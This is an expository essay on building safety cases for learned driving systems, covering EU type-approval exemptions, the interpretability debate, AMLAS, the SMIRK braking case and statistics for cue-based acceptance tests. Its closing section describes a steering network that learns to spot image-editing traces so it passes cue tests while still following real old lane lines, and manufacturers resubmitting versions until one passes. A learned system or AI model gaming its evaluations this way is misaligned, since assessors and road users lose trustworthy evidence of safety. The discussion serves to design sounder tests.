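Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end models may not meet every requirement of Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, although the rules aim to be technology-neutral. Their slides, from seven weeks after the Dutch approval, cite Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law (Regulation 2018/858) as the process for exempting such models.

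Article 39 allows an authority to approve a vehicle whose new technology is incompatible with an existing rule. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and submit test results proving that protection is at least equivalent to what the rule provides. The authority may then grant a provisional approval while the European Commission decides whether to authorise the approval for the whole EU. The provisional approval is valid only in the authority's own country, though other member states may accept it on their roads. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

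Article 39 requires a comparison with the rule that the vehicle doesn't meet. Suppose the rule requires drivers to confirm each lane change, and a new system changes lanes without confirmation. The manufacturer then has to show that unconfirmed lane changes are as safe as confirmed ones. It could use test drives, counts of near misses and data on how quickly drivers intervene. Favourable results would be evidence about the safety of lane changes in the conditions tested, but they wouldn't show how the system locates the lane.

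The safety of any supervised system depends heavily on the driver. If a network makes a dangerous steering error once every 10,000 km and drivers correct 99% of these errors, one goes uncorrected every million kilometres. If they correct only 95%, one goes uncorrected every 200,000 km, which makes the system five times as dangerous with the same network. A camera that watches the driver's eyes can establish that they are pointing at the road, but not that the driver would recognise an unexpected turn of the wheel as a mistake and correct it within a second.

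In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, worked with Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway to propose stricter conditions for counting a person taking over from an automated system as suitably engaged. The person would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have demonstrated an appropriate response. The proposal concerns Regulation No. 185 rather than supervised driving, but a measured response would be better evidence of attention there too.

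Article 39 doesn't require the manufacturer or the authority to publish the test results. Outsiders therefore depend on voluntary disclosure to learn whether the tests for such an approval included any experiment on the network's decision cues.

Other countries would have a particular reason to want a test of which cues the network uses, because the meaning of a cue can change at a border. In Germany and the Netherlands, yellow lines at roadworks mark a temporary layout and override the white ones. On American roads, a yellow line permanently separates traffic in opposite directions. A network trained mainly on American driving could treat a temporary lane line as the boundary with oncoming traffic, or follow whichever line had the stronger contrast. Test drives through Dutch roadworks would show whether the car usually drove through them correctly. To find out whether the network had learned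 the rule, a tester could take images of those roadworks and change only the yellow lines to white. If the planned path stayed the same, the network was probably relying on something other than the colour, such as the cones or the car ahead.

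## What interpretability evidence a safety case would need

No rule yet requires a test like recolouring the yellow lines, so a manufacturer has to decide whether its safety case needs one. Computer scientists and safety engineers disagree about how well anyone must understand a learned system before relying on it. Some want high-stakes systems to be interpretable by design, and others treat explanation as one kind of evidence among several. One could also argue that thorough testing and independent safeguards are enough.

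### The dispute over whether interpretability is necessary

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An interpretable model usually has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so people can follow the calculation itself. A black box needs a separate explanation, typically a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be right every time, because then nobody would need the black box. If it is right 90% of the time, users don't know which tenth of the explanations are wrong.

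A simple model that imitates another model well may still use different information. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary model, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The same mistake is easy to make with steering. A simple model might predict a network's steering almost perfectly from the position of the lane paint, but the network could still be following the kerb, which usually runs parallel to the paint.

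Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When her group worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. But the inputs to these models are already meaningful, while a steering network's inputs are pixels. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, though she argues that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

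TaxiNet, the aircraft system, steers using a formula that anyone can check, but a network estimates the formula's two inputs from the image, perhaps by using skid marks. This readable design helps because an engineer can test those estimates separately. The engineer still needs to find out which cues produced them.

Rudin's objection to explanations applies to heat maps, which show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a picture of a dog. The objection has less force against cue experiments, because a tester who moves a lane line and records the steering is measuring the original network rather than an imitation of it. The measurement may still be incomplete.

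Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* that explanations are needed because nobody can test a driving model in every situation. Developers and certification bodies need to know when a model fails and verify that those situations lie outside its ODD. The paper warns that developers may choose after-the-fact explanations because they are persuasive rather than accurate. It also says that passengers need short explanations, while regulators and courts need precise and exhaustive ones. A display that reassures passengers therefore adds little to a safety case.

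Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) take a middle position in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They always require evidence of a model's performance and robustness. They call interpretability a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a system but is a safety requirement only if engineers can link it to a safety outcome. Two of the group, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, have also written with John McDermid about the role of explainability in assuring medical machine learning.

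The case for doing without interpretability is that harm comes from what a car does, whatever cues its network used. A rule such as "follow the brightest line" is easy to understand but would still steer a car into a barrier at roadworks. If a separate system reliably prevents the crash, nobody needs to know why the network made the mistake. Zhao and colleagues come close to this position when they suggest basing confidence on a simple safety subsystem. Hawkins and colleagues accept part of the argument, since they allow redundant components that don't use machine learning to reduce the burden of proof on the learned one.

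In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system whose models do not explain their outputs. They rely on testing and safeguards. They call interpretability vital for any system that controls a machine, but they gave it only medium priority in the design.

The argument from safeguards faces two good objections. First, a safeguard helps only if it still works when the network fails, and showing that it does requires evidence about the cues each of them uses. Second, a safeguard doesn't help engineers repair the network. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how to change a model that fails a test, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the usual remedy as repeatedly collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

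For camera-based steering, the York position seems the most reasonable. If the safety case claims that the car will be safe on roads unlike those in the tests, it needs evidence that the cues the network uses will be present on those roads. The developer doesn't have to understand every calculation in the network.

### How AMLAS builds a safety case

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It applies mainly to models, such as the steering network PilotNet, that learn from labelled examples before release and stay fixed afterwards. Each of its six stages produces documents and test results, along with a template for the argument that connects them. The last column of the table, which is not part of AMLAS, shows where evidence about a steering network's cues could be added.

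| Stage | What the engineers do | Where cue evidence could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet, given the other components and the human's role | Show whether the safeguards depend on the network's cues |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Limit how far a named shortcut may move the steering |
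| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Include scenes where cues conflict or disappear |
| 4. Model learning | Train several models, test them and record why they chose one | Compare the models' cue reliance as well as their errors |
| 5. Verification | Have independent testers check every requirement on new data | Run cue experiments on scenes the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and monitor it in use | Detect lost cues, and repeat the experiments after updates |

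The requirements become more specific from stage to stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. "Identify" is too vague to train a model on, so the engineers might require the model to detect people with at least 93% accuracy and place them within 5 pixels of their true position. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify a "semantic gap". The gap is especially wide for steering, because "follow the road" could mean following the lane markings, the kerb or the car ahead.

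In the data stage, the engineers check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is hard to achieve even for a simple task. With 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. The engineers have to identify which are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable. Knowing the network's cues would help them decide which gaps matter. If experiments showed that a steering network follows the kerb, missing pictures of broken kerbs would be more worrying than missing pictures of unusual cars.

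Verification can use tests, mathematical proofs or both. Hawkins and colleagues add that testing interpretability may require people, such as experts to judge the explanations a system generates. Expert judgement would be a poor test of which cues a steering network uses, because experts can find a false explanation convincing. Editing an image and recording the steering angle the network then produces gives better evidence.

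### What the SMIRK case shows about cues

SMIRK is open-source software that runs only in a simulator. When radar detects an object ahead and a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks whether the camera image contains a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the result also passes simple rules for physical plausibility, the car brakes. The ODD is deliberately easy, limited to rural roads in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

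Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to make the safety case. They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. To test for the second, they placed spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids on the road. On the verification data, the pedestrian network raised false alarms in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1%. About half came from pyramids. The rest involved children, mostly because the network had drawn an inaccurate box around a real child. The anomaly detector rejected all the pyramids and reduced the false alarm rate to 0.015%.

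This met the requirement without establishing why the network mistook pyramids for people. The network may have learned a shortcut from its training data. A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, so if pedestrians were the only objects on the road, a network could learn to call any object a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found that adding images of cylinders was essential for teaching the network to tell people from simple shapes. A follow-up experiment could change a pyramid's height, colour and outline separately and record which change stops the false alarms. The results would help predict whether the network would also brake for a traffic cone or a signpost.

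On the verification data, the anomaly detector increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 4,255 to 7,017. The data contained three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. According to the published breakdown by sex and age, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses (92%) were images of the road worker.

All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. The overall miss rate at that range was 3.2%, well below the limit of 7%. But if the three figures appeared in about the same number of close images, SMIRK missed the road worker in more than 8% of the close images that showed him. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately as the most difficult group, but they did not analyse the road worker separately. SMIRK avoided him in all four driving tests in which he appeared. The misses still matter because the system never checks an object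 again once the anomaly detector has rejected it.

The detector's cues are therefore also unknown, like those of the network it checks. It may have reacted to the road worker's clothes, his outline or something else. A tester could put his clothes on one of the figures from the training data and record whether the detector rejects that figure. If it does, the safety case needs a requirement about clothing, which a tester could not have identified from an average over all pedestrians.

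### An illustrative safety-case fragment for steering

The following fragment of a safety case is a hypothetical example for a driverless shuttle that steers by camera on town streets, in daylight, at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its main claim is that the network steers by cues available throughout the operational design domain (ODD). The claim assumes that a survey has found lane paint or a visible kerb at every point on the permitted streets.

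| Sub-claim | Evidence | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions have identified the cues | Testers move and erase paint and kerb, separately and together, then move everything else | Moving everything else produces at most 5% of the response to moving the whole scene |
| No known shortcut moves the steering too far | Testers add or move shadows, old lines, asphalt seams, parked cars and banners | 0.6 degrees at the front wheels |
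| The car detects the loss of a cue in time | Testers erase paint or kerb during closed-loop drives | Correction begins within 0.87 seconds |
| The manufacturer repeats the tests after each update | Dated results for every version of the network and cameras | No release without a pass |

Moving everything except the paint and the kerb partly compensates for an incomplete list of cues. Suppose moving the whole scene 0.3 m changes the steering by 2.5 degrees, but moving only the buildings, trees and parked cars changes it by 0.1 degrees. Then none of those objects has much influence in that scene, even if nobody has tested them individually. The test would miss a cue that doesn't move with the scenery, such as the brightness of the sky or the car's recent steering. It could also miss a backup cue that the network uses only when both the paint and the kerb are gone.

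The 0.6-degree limit comes from the drift formula for closed-loop driving. At 10 m/s, with 2.7 m between the axles, a constant error of 0.6 degrees moves the car about 0.2 m sideways in one second, a quarter of the 0.8 m margin on each side of the car. At 30 m/s, the same error would move the car 1.7 m, so a manufacturer that raised the speed would have to tighten the limit.

The time limit assumes that losing a cue causes a larger steering error of 2 degrees, which accelerates the car sideways at 1.3 m/s². If the backup system steers back at 2 m/s², it has to start within 0.87 seconds to keep the car in its lane. Detecting the loss that quickly is difficult. When Borg and colleagues gave their anomaly detector the whole image, it recognised changes such as nightfall and heavy fog but not small objects. It worked better when they gave it only the area around the detected object. A detector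 for missing lane paint would probably also have to focus on the paint, but engineers can design it that way only after finding out that the network depends on paint.

AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. For learned steering, they would also have to repeat the cue experiments. A new camera position should count as an update even if the network's weights haven't changed.

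### An acceptance test with 299 scenes

For the sub-claim about shortcuts, the manufacturer and assessor could agree on a simple test. A tester picks 299 independent scenes from the ODD at random and adds an old lane line to each. A scene counts as a failure if the line moves the steering by more than 0.6 degrees. If there are no failures, the test supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because a network that failed in exactly 1% of scenes would pass with a probability of

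0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The scenes have to be independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 299 frames in half a minute, but those frames show one street in one kind of light. To allow one failure, the assessor has to choose that rule in advance and use 473 scenes.

Testing several shortcuts makes it more likely that at least one test misses a failure. Suppose a network fails in 1% of scenes for each of ten shortcuts. Each test has about a 5% chance of missing this, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one test misses it is about 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 528 scenes for each shortcut.

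A pass also doesn't mean that failures are rare on the road. If the shuttle meets a misleading old line every 10 km and follows it 1% of the time, it makes a dangerous error about once every 1,000 km. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 scenes, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 test scenes without a failure. A computer can edit that many, but the manufacturer still has to collect them, and someone has to check that the edits look realistic.

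The test covers only one shortcut, and the edited line may not look like real worn paint. It measures steering in single scenes, not in closed-loop driving. It also doesn't show whether the correct steering was safe to begin with, since a car whose network ignores the old line could still hit a cyclist. This fragment of the safety case supports only a claim about cues, and the full case would need other evidence about braking, other road users and hardware failures.

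### How the driver's role changes the evidence

Hawkins and colleagues allow for a human who can take over, but they want engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. How much a driver can contribute depends on the hazard. In their analysis of SMIRK, Borg and colleagues assumed that a driver could easily brake for a pedestrian the system had missed, but could not counteract sudden braking for a pedestrian who wasn't there.

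Steering errors fall between these extremes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can correct a wrong command if it adds no more than about 0.55 m/s² of sideways acceleration. That limit corresponds to an error at the front wheels of 0.85 degrees at 10 m/s, but less than 0.1 degrees at 30 m/s. In town, supervision can therefore justify a looser limit on the network's reliance on shortcuts. It can hardly do so on a motorway, where the safety case has to show that sudden errors are rare.

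| Use | Who corrects an error | Cue evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised steering | The driver, if the error is small or slow | Experiments on shortcuts that could cause sudden errors, and measured driver reactions |
| Driverless in a small area | An automatic system | All four sub-claims, tested on every permitted street |
| Driverless anywhere | An automatic system | All four sub-claims, tested for every kind of road, marking and season the car could meet |

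Aviation guidance also considers the human's role. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the European aviation regulator, EASA, has published a concept paper giving guidance on "Level 1" machine learning, which assists a human. The closest equivalent on the road is supervised steering, so a manufacturer could not simply apply that guidance to a driverless car. The same paper reports that an American aerospace institute made recommendations on interpretability alongside robustness, safety assurance and run-time assurance. This combination resembles the York position.

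In a small area, the manufacturer can replace sampling with a nearly complete survey. A fleet serving 50 km of streets could record an image every 5 m in each direction, which gives 20,000 images. Editing each one to cover the nine combinations of paint and kerb would produce 180,000 test images, and a computer processing 20 a second would finish in two and a half hours. The survey goes out of date when roadworks begin, so the fleet also needs a way to detect changes and avoid the affected streets.

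If the car operates only in a small area, the network can learn to steer by particular buildings. It might steer perfectly by a familiar shopfront until the owner repaints it. The manufacturer could test the network on similar streets elsewhere, or it could accept this reliance if the car detects such changes in time. If it accepts the reliance, the main claim would fail because the shopfront is available on only one street, and the safety case would need a different argument.

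If a car is allowed to drive itself anywhere, testing on a random sample can miss a serious local problem. Suppose 1% of all roads have an unusual kind of marking, and the network fails on half of them. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, which gives it a 22% chance of passing the 299-scene test. In a country that uses this marking on every road, it would fail half the time. The manufacturer has to test each kind of marking separately, but can only test the kinds it knows about. Evidence about the network's cues is most valuable for this kind of use, because nobody can drive on every road in advance, but it is also hardest to complete.

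### Training a network to pass

A manufacturer could add edited images to the training data until its network passes the cue tests. Training on thousands of misplaced lane lines may teach the network to check lines against the kerb, which would make it safer. But the network could instead learn to detect traces of the editing program and ignore any line the program had drawn, much as some PilotNet networks steered by traces of image-warping software. It would then pass the tests and still follow a real old lane line at roadworks.

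Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers, because a developer who knows which samples cause failures can fix those samples without fixing the general fault. In the SMIRK project, engineers from a separate company tested the network on figures and shapes that the developers had not used. A cue test would also need to hide its image-editing methods from the developers. The tester could use several editing programs, search for real roads where the cues conflict, and cover or repaint lines on a test track, which would leave no digital traces for the network to recognise.

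Repeated attempts are harder to prevent. Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Even if every attempt uses 299 new scenes and nobody learns from the failures, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64%. The assessor should therefore record every attempt and demand more scenes after each failure. The manufacturer could still run similar tests privately and submit only the version that did best, but luck in those tests wouldn't make that version more likely to pass on the assessor's new scenes.
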